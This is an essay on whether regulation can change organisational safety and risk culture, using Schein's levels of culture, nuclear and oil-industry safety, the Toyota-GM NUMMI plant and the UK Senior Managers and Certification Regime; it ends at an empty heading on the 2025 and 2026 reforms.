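# Can regulation change an organisation's culture, or must culture grow from within?

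## What organisational culture is and how regulation might reach it

Organisational culture is the body of assumptions, values and habits that an organisation's members share and pass on to newcomers. Safety culture is the part that affects how people notice, discuss and handle danger. In banking, and in the European Union's code of practice for AI, the usual term is risk culture, meaning shared attitudes and habits towards risk. Regulators of nuclear plants, oil rigs, banks and now AI companies have asked firms to have a good safety or risk culture. Many researchers who study organisations doubt that anyone can create a culture by ordering it.

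A regulator can order a firm to set up a telephone number or web form through which staff can report hazards anonymously, and an inspector can confirm in an afternoon that it exists, but staff may still not use it. Boeing, the American aircraft maker, had an anonymous reporting channel called Speak Up when a panel of outside experts examined its safety culture in a study that Congress ordered in 2020. Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024) reports that employees told the panel they distrusted the channel's anonymity and preferred to take problems straight to their managers. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that some of the employees who check the company's planes doubted they could raise a problem without fear of retaliation.

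### Three levels of culture

The usual way of describing this gap comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist. *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1984) defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has worked out while coping with its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough for the group to think them valid and teach them to new members as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Schein's later textbook, *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), sorts what an observer meets in an organisation into three levels of visibility. The reporting line has elements at all three levels.

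The surface level of culture consists of what Schein calls artifacts, which are visible practices and objects. Here they include the telephone number, the posters that advertise it, the office that handles the calls, and the monthly count of reports. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example of Egyptian and Maya pyramids, which look alike, though the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Maya ones were both tombs and temples. Twelve reports in a year might mean that the plant has few hazards, that staff are frightened, or that they settle most things informally with a supervisor.

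Espoused values, the level below artifacts, are what an organisation's members say they believe. For example, a chief executive may tell staff that the firm wants to hear bad news and that nobody will suffer for bringing it. The statement may describe how the firm will respond, or it may be only an aspiration. Schein describes Hewlett-Packard, which publicly prized teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

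The deepest level consists of basic assumptions, beliefs so familiar that nobody thinks of them as beliefs. Everyone at one plant may know that people who report faults do not get promoted, while at another it may not occur to anyone to walk past a leaking valve. Schein describes a subordinate who can see that the boss's plan will fail but keeps quiet, because contradicting a superior would make the superior lose face. When the plan fails and the boss asks what the subordinate would have done, an honest answer would also make the boss lose face. A reporting line in such a workplace would go unused, and no one there would feel that they were hiding anything.

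Schein places the essence of culture at this deepest level. He argues that assumptions form as a group's solutions keep working, and that they resist change because questioning them makes people anxious. The safety researcher Frank Guldenmund applies the scheme to dangerous industries in a chapter of *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (2018), edited by Gilbert, Journé and colleagues. He warns that the outer layers can be a façade: no company will announce that it does not care about safety, so a slogan such as "zero accidents" is weak evidence that it does.

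Part of the dispute over regulation is about which of these levels count as culture. If culture means only the deepest assumptions, the claim that regulators cannot change it is close to true by definition, because the definition includes only what is hardest to change. If it also includes shared habits, a regulator who gets a workforce into the habit of reporting faults has already changed some of the culture, whatever the staff privately think. The broader definition is better for judging regulation, provided that one specifies each time which level has changed.

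### How safety culture entered regulation

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. People in the nuclear industry adopted the term without agreeing on its meaning, which the group tried to settle in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance", as an overriding priority.

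The group divided safety culture into two components. One is a framework that management must provide: a safety policy, clear lines of authority, enough trained staff, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. The other is the attitude of staff at all levels working within it. Regulators can inspect the framework fairly directly but the attitude hardly at all. Yet the group held that good practices fall short if people apply them "mechanically". It wanted operators to stop before a task and ask what could go wrong and what would happen if it did. It also expected everyone in the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

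Two features of the IAEA's treatment have since caused problems. Its definition describes only a good safety culture, so a plant where staff conceal mistakes would seem to have none. It is more useful to say that every hazardous organisation has a safety culture and that some of these cultures are bad. The group also held that intangible attitudes "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", which an assessor can use as indicators. Schein calls it "especially dangerous" to infer assumptions from artifacts alone. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because attitudes probably do leave visible traces, but the same trace can come from quite different attitudes, as the twelve reports a year did.

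The quickest way round the difficulty is to ask the staff, and a survey of this kind measures safety climate. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, define climate as the perceptions that members of an organisation share of its safety policies, procedures and practices. Climate concerns what people see happening around them, so it differs from an attitude such as fatalism about accidents. Griffin and Curcuruto treat a climate survey as a snapshot that gives an indication of the underlying culture, and they note that many studies with "safety culture" in the title measured climate with a questionnaire. For the reporting line, a survey could establish that most staff think managers welcome reports, but it would be less likely to reveal a belief too familiar for anyone to put into words.

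### Kinds of rule

A regulator who wants to influence any of this can choose from several kinds of rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies them by the stage of a firm's work they target: planning, acting or output.

Prescriptive regulation targets what a firm does by requiring or forbidding specific actions or equipment. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) gives the example of an order to install a particular type of valve. Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, as when a building's owner must show that all the occupants can get out within a stated time. Management-based regulation targets how a firm plans. It requires the firm to plan for and manage its own risks, and to show that it does.

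The rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued for meat and poultry plants in 1996 are of this last type. Government inspectors had long relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which seldom reveals microbes. Under the new rules, Coglianese and Lazer explain, each plant must list the hazards at every stage of its own process. It must then find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, decide what to do when a reading goes over, and keep records. The department neither sets the limits nor approves the plan beforehand, though its inspectors may examine the plan and the records later. A safety management system is the set of procedures, roles and checks that a firm writes down for finding and controlling hazards, and the law now requires one in several industries.

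These labels cause a good deal of confusion. The National Academies point out that some professionals call a requirement to have a management programme "performance-based", even though such a requirement is prescriptive in the ordinary sense because it tells firms how to manage themselves.

These kinds of regulation differ considerably in how far they can reach culture. A prescriptive rule can put the reporting line in place but do little more. A performance-based rule needs a measurable result, and willingness to speak up is hard to measure well, because a target for the number of reports would draw many trivial ones. Management-based regulation comes closest to culture because it makes managers study the dangers in their own firm instead of working through someone else's list, but a firm can still write the plan, file it and carry on as before. Norway addressed culture more directly in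 2002, when it required its petroleum companies to have a "sound health, safety and environment culture", as *Regulating the intangible* recounts.

### Who imposes, and what changes

"Imposing a culture" can mean that top managers try to change the culture of their own staff, or that a regulator tries to change a firm's culture from outside. Most research on organisations deals with the first case, as does Schein, who sees leaders as the original source of a group's beliefs. This research applies to regulators only with some adjustment. Managers choose whom to hire and promote, and staff watch every day what they do when safety costs money. A regulator lacks this influence and must usually work through the managers, so whatever makes culture hard for them to change makes it harder still for the regulator. But a regulator can do things that no manager can, such as penalising the whole firm,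 binding its competitors to the same standard, and giving senior managers a new reason to care. The success or failure of managers' efforts at one company therefore does not show whether a regulator could have changed its culture.

Whether regulation can change culture also depends on what counts as success. Suppose a regulator orders the reporting line and checks on it two years later. Staff may be using it, which is a change in conduct. Managers may now say they value bad news, which is a change in stated values. Or staff may now take it for granted that they should report faults, which is a change in assumptions. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, staff may file reports only because a supervisor counts them, and stop once the supervisor no longer does.

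Changed conduct is enough for many purposes, at least while somebody is checking. The reason to want more is that rules and checks cover only what their writers foresaw. When something happens that no procedure mentions, or when no one is looking, what people do depends much more on what they consider normal. The IAEA's group asked for more than mechanical obedience for this reason.

### From a rule to fewer accidents

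Even if a regulator changes a firm's assumptions, further steps must follow before accidents fall. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and Elvik (2021), in *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?*, reviewed studies of regulators' attempts to influence safety culture in aviation, shipping, rail, road transport and Norwegian petroleum. They describe the process between such an attempt and a fall in accidents as a black box containing at least six links. For the reporting line, the links are as follows.

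1. Rules and regulators: the agency's own staff must understand the rule and think it worth pursuing.
2. Regulators and companies: the firm's managers must respond with something more than a telephone number.
3. Managers and employees: the workforce must believe what the managers tell them about it.
4. Shared thinking and shared acting: a common belief that reporting matters must go together with a common habit of reporting.
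5. Culture and behaviour: the individual technician who finds a crack late on a Friday must in fact report it.
6. Behaviour and accidents: the reports must concern the hazards that cause accidents, and someone must fix them.

The three researchers conclude that an attempt can succeed or fail at every one of these. The Swedish Transport Agency, for example, made safety culture part of its regulatory strategy for all the sectors it oversees. Nævestad and Phillips (2018), in *The relevance of safety culture as a regulatory concept and management strategy*, found a strong focus on it in aviation and rail, little explicit focus in shipping and none in road transport. They trace the differences to factors including the legislation in each sector and the regulators' own priorities and competence. A strategy can therefore stall inside the agency that adopted it. Regulators also have cultures of their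 own, and *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?* cites research that lists independence and moral courage among the elements specific to regulators' cultures.

A later study of the same agency, *The limits of soft safety regulation* (2022), examined how companies took up the strategy. In sectors where the law already required a safety management system, firms worked on things such as reporting and continuous improvement to keep the system working. Road hauliers and bus companies, which had no such duty, did not focus on safety culture. This suggests that encouragement works best on top of a binding requirement, but the sectors also differ in business structure and competition, and either could explain some of the contrast.

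Trust is the weak point between managers and employees. At Boeing, for example, the panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and workers. At the far end of the chain, injuries to people in Norwegian passenger shipping fell while accidents to ships rose under the safety management rules that came into force in the late 1990s, according to *One size fits all?* (2016). These totals cannot show which link failed or what would have happened without the rules, but they do show that a regulator who counts only injuries may miss a growing danger to the ship.

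The more links the chain has, the less likely it is that all of them hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all six hold is then about 26%. Making one link perfectly reliable raises this only to about 33%, while improving every link to 0.9 raises it to 53%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and links can also hold in part. They are also unlikely to be independent, since a firm whose managers take the regulator seriously may well be one whose staff trust the managers, which would make the true figure higher than this calculation gives. Some safety rules don't depend on every link, such as a legal requirement to fit a relief valve, which will open under pressure whatever the staff believe about reporting.

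## The case that culture must grow from within

People who hold that culture must grow from within can accept that a regulator may get an organisation to set up a reporting line, and even get its members to use it, but they deny that this creates a culture. They think a culture comes from what the members have been through together, which no outsider can supply.

### Something an organisation has, or something it is

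In 1983 the organisation theorist Linda Smircich reviewed the research on culture and showed that it rested on conflicting assumptions about what culture is. Linstead (2011) recounts in *Organizational Culture in a Wider Field* that later writers took from her a distinction between culture as something an organisation has and culture as something it is.

Managers can try to adjust a culture if it is something the organisation has, like its pay scales. But if the organisation is itself a culture, made up of meanings that its members share and continually remake, there is no separate part to adjust. Staff will then interpret a regulator's order through the same culture that the regulator hoped to change. In a plant where people expect bosses to look for culprits, for example, a new hotline looks like a way of finding them.

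People who believe culture must grow from within accept that cultures change. According to *Employee reactions to planned organizational culture change* (Tasoulis, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), they doubt only that anyone can change a culture in a predictable direction, because employees reinterpret whatever their leaders do.

The distinction doesn't prove much by itself. Nobody thinks of a language as equipment that its speakers own, yet governments have changed how people spell. Whether managers can manage culture also depends on how deeply one defines it, which is why Alvesson (1989), in *Concepts of Organizational Culture and Presumed Links to Efficiency*, thought the debate rather unfruitful. He expected that clever managers could change norms of behaviour at work. To get beyond definitions, the sceptic needs to explain why the deeper parts of a culture are hard to change by order, and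 Schein's account of how groups learn offers an explanation.

### How a solution becomes an assumption

Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, argues that the assumptions a group holds today began as solutions to earlier problems. In *Levels of culture*, he gives the example of a firm in trouble, where a manager proposes more advertising because she believes that advertising always increases sales. Her colleagues have never faced the problem, so they hear the claim only as her belief, which they can dispute. If they follow her advice, sales recover, and everyone credits the advertising, they begin to share her belief. After further successes they no longer think of it as a belief, and anyone who questions it seems ignorant or even insane. Finally they teach it to newcomers, which Schein regards as a further test, because a group finds out whether its members agree only when it has to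 decide what to pass on.

A regulator's order can replace the manager's proposal, and penalties can make staff act on it. But the order can't provide the shared experience of success. For that, technicians would have to see repeatedly that someone repaired the cracks they reported and that nobody suffered for reporting them.

Groups find it harder to learn what works in safety than in advertising. They can see a rise in sales, but when a report prevents a crash, they see only the delay it caused. Staying silent usually seems to work, because the plane leaves on time and lands safely. If groups keep whatever appears to solve their problems, a workforce left to itself can learn dangerous habits by the process Schein describes. His account therefore gives a reason to doubt that habits people are ordered to adopt will last, and an equally good reason not to leave a safety culture to develop on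 its own.

Fear makes some habits especially durable. Schein argues that a group will drop a practice it adopted to solve a problem once the practice visibly stops working. But the group may indefinitely repeat a practice it adopted to avoid something frightening, because its members never test whether the danger is still there. Suppose a plant manager once humiliated an engineer who brought bad news. Staff who have kept quiet ever since won't discover that the manager's successor wants to hear bad news, because finding out would mean risking humiliation. Someone has to show them that the cause of the fear has gone, or give them another way to avoid it. Schein adds that people give up old habits only when they have evidence that the habits are failing and feel secure enough to face it. A regulator's penalty may provide that evidence, but it does little to make people feel secure.

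Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, describes an aerospace company that prided itself on trusting its employees, who worked flexible hours and monitored their own work without time clocks. After it emerged that other firms in the industry had overcharged the government, legislators imposed controls on every contractor, and this company had to install time clocks. According to Schein, the controls undermined a climate of trust that had taken 30 years to build. He left open whether the company would gradually stop assuming that people can be trusted or would find some way to discount the clocks. This is a single anecdote without a reported outcome, but it suggests that an outside rule can affect how people feel about their workplace, and that a regulator may find it easier to damage trust than to create it.

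### One order, several readings

According to Schein, an organisation has a single culture only if its members have had the same experiences, and in a large firm they mostly haven't. Joanne Martin, in *Cultures in Organizations* (1992), sorts research on culture by how much agreement the researchers expect to find. Those who take the integration perspective look for beliefs that the whole organisation shares, and expect its stories, slogans and practices to reinforce one another. Those who take the differentiation perspective find agreement only within subcultures, such as a maintenance crew or a sales department, which may cooperate, clash or ignore each other. From the fragmentation perspective, people agree only temporarily and on particular issues, and ambiguity is normal. Martin insists that these are ways of looking at an organisation, not types of organisation, so a researcher can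 study the same firm from all three.

Harris and Ogbonna (1998), in *A three-perspective approach to understanding culture in retail organizations*, tried out the scheme in interviews with managers and staff at three large retail companies. Accounts varied with rank. Head office staff, particularly senior ones, tended to describe a united company, store managers tended to describe separate groups, and shopfloor workers often gave accounts close to fragmentation. A regulator who deals mainly with head office is therefore talking to the people most likely to report a single culture. Linstead mentions a related warning from his earlier work with Robert Grafton-Small that a company that asserts its culture strongly may be covering up powerful tensions.

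Groups within such a firm would interpret an order to report hazards differently. Directors might take it as confirmation of an openness they already believe in, supervisors might see another number that head office will use against them, and contract workers might assume it is meant for permanent staff. Martin cites a study by Jermier that portrays the same factory worker twice, once as accepting management's assurances that the job is safe and once as disbelieving them and angry.

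Subcultures can also help a reformer. Schein notes that leaders who want to change an organisation can promote people from subcultures that already favour the change. A plant whose engineers have always reported faults may need to give those engineers more influence, which is a smaller task than creating a culture. Complete agreement is not obviously desirable either. Alvesson remarks that it would probably be grotesque if a chief executive, a typist, a factory worker and a salesman all held the same norms and acted on them alike.

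### What happened when managers tried

Much of the field evidence comes from Emmanuel Ogbonna and his co-authors, who studied culture programmes in British companies, particularly supermarkets. In *Managing organizational culture*, Ogbonna and Harris (1998) examined a recent programme in a single organisation and found changes in its material signs, in people's behaviour and, in some cases, in their values. But they warned that the change in values might be "instrumental value compliance", meaning that staff had adopted the new values because it was useful to do so. Researchers have difficulty detecting this in interviews, because staff who believe in the new values and staff who adopt them to advance their careers will say much the same thing.

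Ogbonna and Wilkinson (2003), in *The false promise of organizational culture change*, studied middle managers at a leading British grocery chain who had to change their own outlook and persuade their subordinates to change. They used detailed interviews and company documents, which they read in the context of industry trends. The managers did behave differently, but Ogbonna and Wilkinson attribute this more to surveillance, direct control and the threat of sanctions than to any change in the managers' values. They note that earlier research had found the same among shopfloor workers. The managers had lost autonomy, were closely monitored and felt insecure about their careers. If the same happens in a hazardous industry, the managers responsible for promoting safety to the workforce will not believe the message themselves.

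These findings are suggestive, but they can't show how often culture programmes fail, because each of the two studies covers one company and has no comparison group. The grocery chain was also restructuring to centralise control, so its managers lost independence during the culture programme, which might have gone better otherwise. *The Style and Structure of Cultures in Organizations* (1995) argues more generally that a decisive test between rival views is unlikely because so much research on culture is qualitative.

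Evidence on the other side also comes from British shops. Tasoulis and colleagues studied the John Lewis Partnership, an employee-owned department store group, as its management tried to replace a culture that people compared to the civil service with one centred on performance. They drew on company newspapers and 59 interviews in two stores, and scored 32 employees below management level on eight conditions, such as training, length of service and how supported they felt by the company. Three combinations of these conditions went with strong attachment to the company, and two with weak attachment. Support from the company and freedom to use initiative mattered throughout, while in some combinations other strengths made up for a lack of participation or of help from supervisors.

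Tasoulis and colleagues conclude that planned culture change can succeed, but they measured success by employees' attachment to the company, which they treat as a sign that employees had accepted the new values. One sales assistant with 18 months' service was counted as highly committed after expressing pride in the company, but also said they had been a devoted John Lewis customer before joining. The programme may have done little to create that kind of attachment. The study is better evidence that staff can react well to a campaign from above than that the campaign changed what they take for granted.

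### The objection to trying

Hugh Willmott, a management scholar, objected to such programmes on moral grounds. His paper *Strength is Ignorance; Slavery is Freedom* (1993) attacked the management writers of the 1980s who urged firms to build "strong cultures", in particular Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, whose bestseller was *In Search of Excellence*. They promised that employees who absorbed values chosen by management could then be trusted to use their own initiative. Willmott compared this promise to the doublethink of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because the firm calls its employees autonomous while shutting out the competing values an autonomous person would choose among. In his view, a successful culture programme would make employees supervise themselves, out of anxiety, shame and guilt at falling short, instead of relying on a supervisor to control what they do.

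Ten years later, in *Renewing Strength*, Willmott (2003) made clear that he objected to the goal of these programmes, which he thought ethically dubious, rather than to their difficulty in reaching it. He also explained that they fall short because employees have loyalties of their own, often find the programmes manipulative, and may respond with "cynical, calculative compliance". He granted that pragmatic managers might settle for such compliance, and that few people still believed a company could manage its culture completely. He was also unconvinced by a newer proposal that employees should choose the values themselves in open discussion. He argued that people who depend on an employer for their wages tend to hide values the employer dislikes or look for another job.

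That last argument should concern a safety regulator, whatever their view of the ethics. The IAEA's advisers wanted operators who would stop and ask what might go wrong, but staff who have learned to recite the company's safety values may be the least willing to say that one of its safety procedures is dangerous.

Willmott's moral objection is much weaker against regulators than against managers. He was writing about values that serve corporate performance, whereas safety rules protect passengers and neighbours who have no say in how the firm treats its staff. A regulator who stops managers from punishing those who report faults also gives employees more freedom to dissent. And the objection applies much more to regulating what people believe than to regulating what they do, because an engineer who must by law report a crack remains free to think the law absurd.

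### From managers to regulators

Managers ran all the retail programmes, so applying the results to regulators is an inference. Schein's list of the ways leaders embed a culture helps test it. The primary ways are what leaders pay attention to and measure, how they react in a crisis, the example they set, whom they reward, and whom they hire, promote and dismiss. The secondary ways, which reinforce these, include procedures, organisational structure and formal statements of philosophy. Regulators can most easily demand procedures and formal statements, both of which are secondary. Senior managers at the grocery chain could also use the primary ways, but they still don't seem to have changed what their middle managers valued.

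A regulator may be better able to influence the culture of an industry than that of a single firm. Ogbonna and Harris (2002), in *Organizational Culture*, compared two culture programmes ten years apart in British food retailing and concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to the culture of the sector. If a firm takes part of its culture from its industry, a regulator may be able to influence that part because it can bind all competitors at once.

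Schein's theory also gives the sceptics only limited support. He says that leaders who want to change a culture may have members "seduced or coerced into adopting new behaviors", and he traces most of a young organisation's solutions to its founders, who usually press them on everyone else. The theory requires that a group try a solution and find that it works, but not that the group thought of it. An order that staff obey, and then find useful, could become part of their culture in the same way as a founder's advice, and more readily if, as some psychologists hold, people's beliefs tend to follow their conduct. The sceptics' position is defensible if it means that members must confirm a practice through their own experience before it becomes culture, whoever first proposed it. Sometimes even that happens too slowly. Schein observes that changing the culture of an extremely maladapted organisation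 invariably means replacing large numbers of people, because those who grew up in it find their assumptions so hard to change.

Compliance without belief can still succeed. The grocery chain's programme largely did, if its purpose was to change how managers behaved. For safety, much depends on whether anyone can see the behaviour. An inspector can check that a worker wears a harness or that a crew has tested a valve, so it makes little difference whether they believe in the precaution. But nobody can see a worry that a technician doesn't mention, so reporting depends far more on willingness.

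The methods that secure visible compliance may even reduce that willingness. Close monitoring and the threat of sanctions were associated with insecurity among the grocery managers, and people who fear for their careers have good reason to keep bad news to themselves. Experiments on fines also raise the concern that a penalty can weaken a person's own motive for doing the right thing. If a regulator relied only on such methods, valves might be better tested, but people might report fewer problems.

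## The case that changed conduct and structure change culture

Some people who think regulation can change culture argue that people come to believe in what they have to practise. They conclude that a law that changes how an organisation's members act, and whom they answer to, will eventually change their values and assumptions. But the British grocery managers changed their behaviour and apparently kept their values, so supporters of this view need to explain when belief follows conduct and when it doesn't.

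Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on several industrial disasters, is a leading advocate of changing conduct. In *Why ‘safety cultures’ don’t work*, he argues that companies spend heavily on campaigns to change how front-line workers and supervisors think and feel about safety, often with disappointing results. He says they should work on "the way we do things around here", a popular definition of culture that concerns actions, because companies can control what people do, whereas changing how they think is "nigh impossible".

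Hopkins's main example is the seatbelt. He remembers when the few people who wore one seemed fussy. Other drivers may have known the statistics, but they ignored them because most had never been hurt in a crash and knew nobody who had. Then many countries made seatbelts compulsory. People grumbled but wore them to avoid a fine, got used to them, and now mostly think them sensible.

This example fits poorly with Schein's theory, which requires a group to see that a practice works before its members take it for granted. Hardly any driver sees a seatbelt work. If Hopkins has the order of events right, habit and the sight of everyone else buckling up were enough to make drivers take seatbelts for granted. That is encouraging for safety rules, because people usually can't see the harm they prevent. But Hopkins is relying on memory, and governments also ran publicity campaigns for seatbelts, so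 the law may not explain the whole change.

Enforcement is also easier on the road than in factories. Hopkins (2005) notes in *New Strategies for Safety Regulators* that police penalise drivers for violations that have harmed nobody. Factory inspectors have usually tried persuasion first, and have prosecuted mainly when a firm defied them or someone got hurt. A firm that expects a warning and time to comply has less reason to form the habit of complying before an inspector visits.

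### What people take seriously

Hopkins thinks the same process has worked in the oil industry, but only for everyday injuries. Drilling crews once saw a missing finger as a badge of honour, and he credits decades of pressure from company leaders with ending that. Four years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, he found very little evidence of a similar change in how the industry dealt with major accidents.

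He attributes this to experience, since almost nobody on a drilling rig has lived through a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well. A crew may therefore rely on one barrier where the standard requires two or three, because one has always held before. *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, a commentary on Hopkins, adds that routine safety procedures won't make such rare disasters less likely, because the events leading up to them are seldom visible in daily work.

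Hopkins proposes making people attend to the early signs of a disaster they have never seen. Air traffic controllers already record and study every case in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, even when the planes are still more than a mile apart. Drilling companies could do the same with well kicks, in which the crew temporarily lose control of the well. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had a kick a month before the disaster and took about 30 minutes to recognise it, which Hopkins considers far too long. Many drillers would think such close attention to kicks excessive, but Hopkins argues that companies can make people take things seriously by monitoring whether they follow the procedure and by changing bonuses that reward speed and output.

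The standing of safety specialists matters as much to him as pay. His 2005 paper describes the reporting lines at the best companies, where each site has a safety manager who reports directly to the head of the site and can also go to a corporate safety manager with access to the chief executive. If the head of the site ignores a warning about corroded pipes, the safety manager can take it to the corporate safety manager, and the chief executive will then hear about it from someone else. Knowing this, the head of the site has a reason to listen the first time, whatever they privately think about safety. The staff who gave the warning then see it acted on, which is the sort of experience that Schein thought a culture grows from.

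Hopkins uses BP, which was drilling the Deepwater Horizon's well, as his example of a company that changed its structure. Before the disaster, he writes, its safety experts had little power and weak links to the corporate centre. They answered to commercial managers, who tended to put production ahead of good engineering. BP reversed this arrangement afterwards, and Hopkins reports that its board now hears the "voices of safety" clearly.

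BP's reorganisation is evidence that a large company can raise the standing of its safety specialists within a few years, but not that the rest of its culture changed. Hopkins gives no figures for what happened on BP's rigs afterwards, and he doesn't describe what its crews came to take for granted. He also remarks that companies are often very good in the years after an accident.

Hopkins doesn't attribute the change to a regulator's order, but he thinks regulators can push companies in this direction. An inspector can seek out a firm's safety staff, take their concerns to senior managers, and press a company whose safety managers have no direct access to top management. The safety researchers Grote and Weichbrodt likewise advise regulators to work through rules. Hopkins adds that a regulator can prosecute a flagrant violation and publicise the case, giving the firm's safety staff a chance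 to make changes they already wanted, though he grants that such a crisis doesn't automatically make anyone safer. All this requires inspectors who can match the industry's best minds, and Hopkins thought the United States lacked them.

Hopkins goes too far when he writes that what people think is "neither here nor there". A driller who thinks counting well kicks is pointless can leave one out. Hopkins also wants companies to keep retelling stories of past disasters because they stir people's feelings. He praises Shell for linking each of its basic safety requirements to a major accident. Shell's rule on emergency shutdown valves, for example, refers to Piper Alpha, where fuel piped from another platform fed a fire for hours. Both points suggest that he needs willing staff. The best evidence that a change of structure can make staff willing comes from a car factory.

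### A car plant under new management

Many people considered the workforce at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, the company's worst. Shook (2010), in *How to Change a Culture*, recalls frequent strikes, constant grievances, sabotage and absenteeism that routinely exceeded 20%. The plant was idle when General Motors and Toyota agreed to run it together. From 1984 it operated as New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), with General Motors' former workers and Toyota's production system. Shook, whom Toyota had hired to help train the workers, reports that absenteeism fell immediately to a steady 2%, and that within a year the plant's quality went from the worst in General Motors to the best.

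His main explanation is a system for stopping the assembly line. When Toyota proposed it, people from General Motors asked whether it really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that the workers would have an obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem. When a worker can't complete a task properly, they signal to a team leader, who comes to help before the time for that task runs out, usually within about a minute. If the two can't fix the problem in time, the leader lets the line halt when it reaches a fixed point.

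NUMMI's example partly answers the worry that enforcement makes people hide problems. NUMMI required workers to reveal problems, but those who did got help almost at once. The fears Schein described persist because nobody dares to test them, whereas a NUMMI worker who doubted that help would come could check on any shift.

Shook contrasts this with what he saw in 1995 at a plant near Detroit owned by one of the three big American carmakers. A worker fitted the wrong part and noticed only after the car had moved on. The nearest button was about 30 paces away, and pressing it would have shut down the whole line and brought a supervisor whose response the worker probably wouldn't have liked. So the worker did nothing, and according to Shook nobody else ever found out. At Fremont, someone with the same attitude to quality could easily have reported the mistake.

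NUMMI also gave its workers security, which Schein thought people need before they will abandon old habits. The company promised to lay people off only as a last resort. In the late 1980s its car sold so badly that the plant had several hundred more workers than it needed. NUMMI then committed in its labour contract to take other steps before laying anyone off, such as shortening operating hours and cutting managers' bonuses. Workers could therefore suggest more efficient ways of working without fearing for their jobs.

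Shook concludes that managers should first change what people do and let their thinking catch up. His figures on absenteeism and quality fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because they measure conduct and its results. His evidence that attitudes changed is what he saw, including the enthusiasm with which workers and their union took up the system. He was also describing a project he had worked on, about 25 years after it began.

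Toyota changed the managers as well as the work. Everyone who supervised others, down to team leaders on hourly pay, spent at least two weeks in Japan working beside people who did the same job. When the trainers asked what they would most like to take home, they always said the ability to solve problems without looking for someone to blame. So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new procedures on workers, since their bosses had also learned to respond differently. The workers had also seen their plant shut down, which gave them a strong reason to turn up when it reopened.

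No regulator took part, and it is hard to see how one could have redesigned every job and trained every supervisor, as Toyota did. A regulator could order a carmaker to let workers stop the line, but the carmaker might well comply by installing a red button 30 paces away. Even General Motors, which had its own managers inside NUMMI, struggled to repeat the result at its other plants.

### Naming the responsible banker

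Britain has tried to change the structure of banks by law. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes its aim as improving banking culture by making individuals responsible.

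The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime together. The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how firms behave. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works. A bank's most senior decision-makers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to fulfil them. The bank also draws up a map of who is responsible for what. It must make named senior managers responsible for certain matters, including the firm's culture and whether its whistleblowing arrangements work, so if nobody uses the reporting line, the regulator knows whom to ask. Each year, the bank itself must also certify that less senior staff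 who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

In 2005, Hopkins advised safety regulators to use personal liability to influence company executives. He cited anecdotes of executives who worked harder at compliance once they realised they might be personally liable. He also observed that Australian company directors, who had long been personally liable under environmental law but only recently under workplace safety law, worried much more about the environment than about safety. Hopkins thought the threat affects even executives who have never been prosecuted, whereas there is little evidence that prosecuting one company deters others. He wanted regulators to target senior executives, because prosecuting junior managers looks like scapegoating.

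The official reviews of the British regime found clearer effects on structure and controls than on culture. For the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019), officials interviewed 45 people, mainly at 15 banks and building societies, and didn't check their answers against documents. Senior managers could explain what they were accountable for, and many firms described stronger leadership on culture from the top. But most firms had begun working on their culture before the regime started, and many couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. The FCA concluded that the regime was mainly helping firms improve their controls, and that it was "not clear to what extent the regime has been linked to culture".

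Senior managers also wanted the FCA to tell them what counts as "reasonable steps". The FCA declined to give a full list because it wanted managers to think about how to prevent misconduct in their own firms. Personal liability had made them attentive, but partly to what would satisfy the regulator.

The PRA's evaluation was more favourable. In its survey, 94% of senior managers said that the regime had brought positive changes in behaviour, and about 95% of firms reported a positive effect on individuals. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, asked whether the PRA's optimism was premature and pointed out that the survey covered less than a tenth of some 1,500 financial institutions. The sample size matters less than who answered, because firms and managers were describing their own behaviour to a regulator that was evaluating its own policy. They had little to gain by telling it that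 the rules had made no difference.

The PRA also had other evidence, including regulatory data and a survey of its own supervisors, who said the regime gave them more influence over firms. But the evidence was weakest on the actions a bank would be reluctant to take. The PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had led banks to cut executives' pay more often or by more when things went wrong. It also found that firms submitted few of the misconduct notifications they were required to make to regulators, which could mean that there was little to report or that firms were keeping quiet.

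### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

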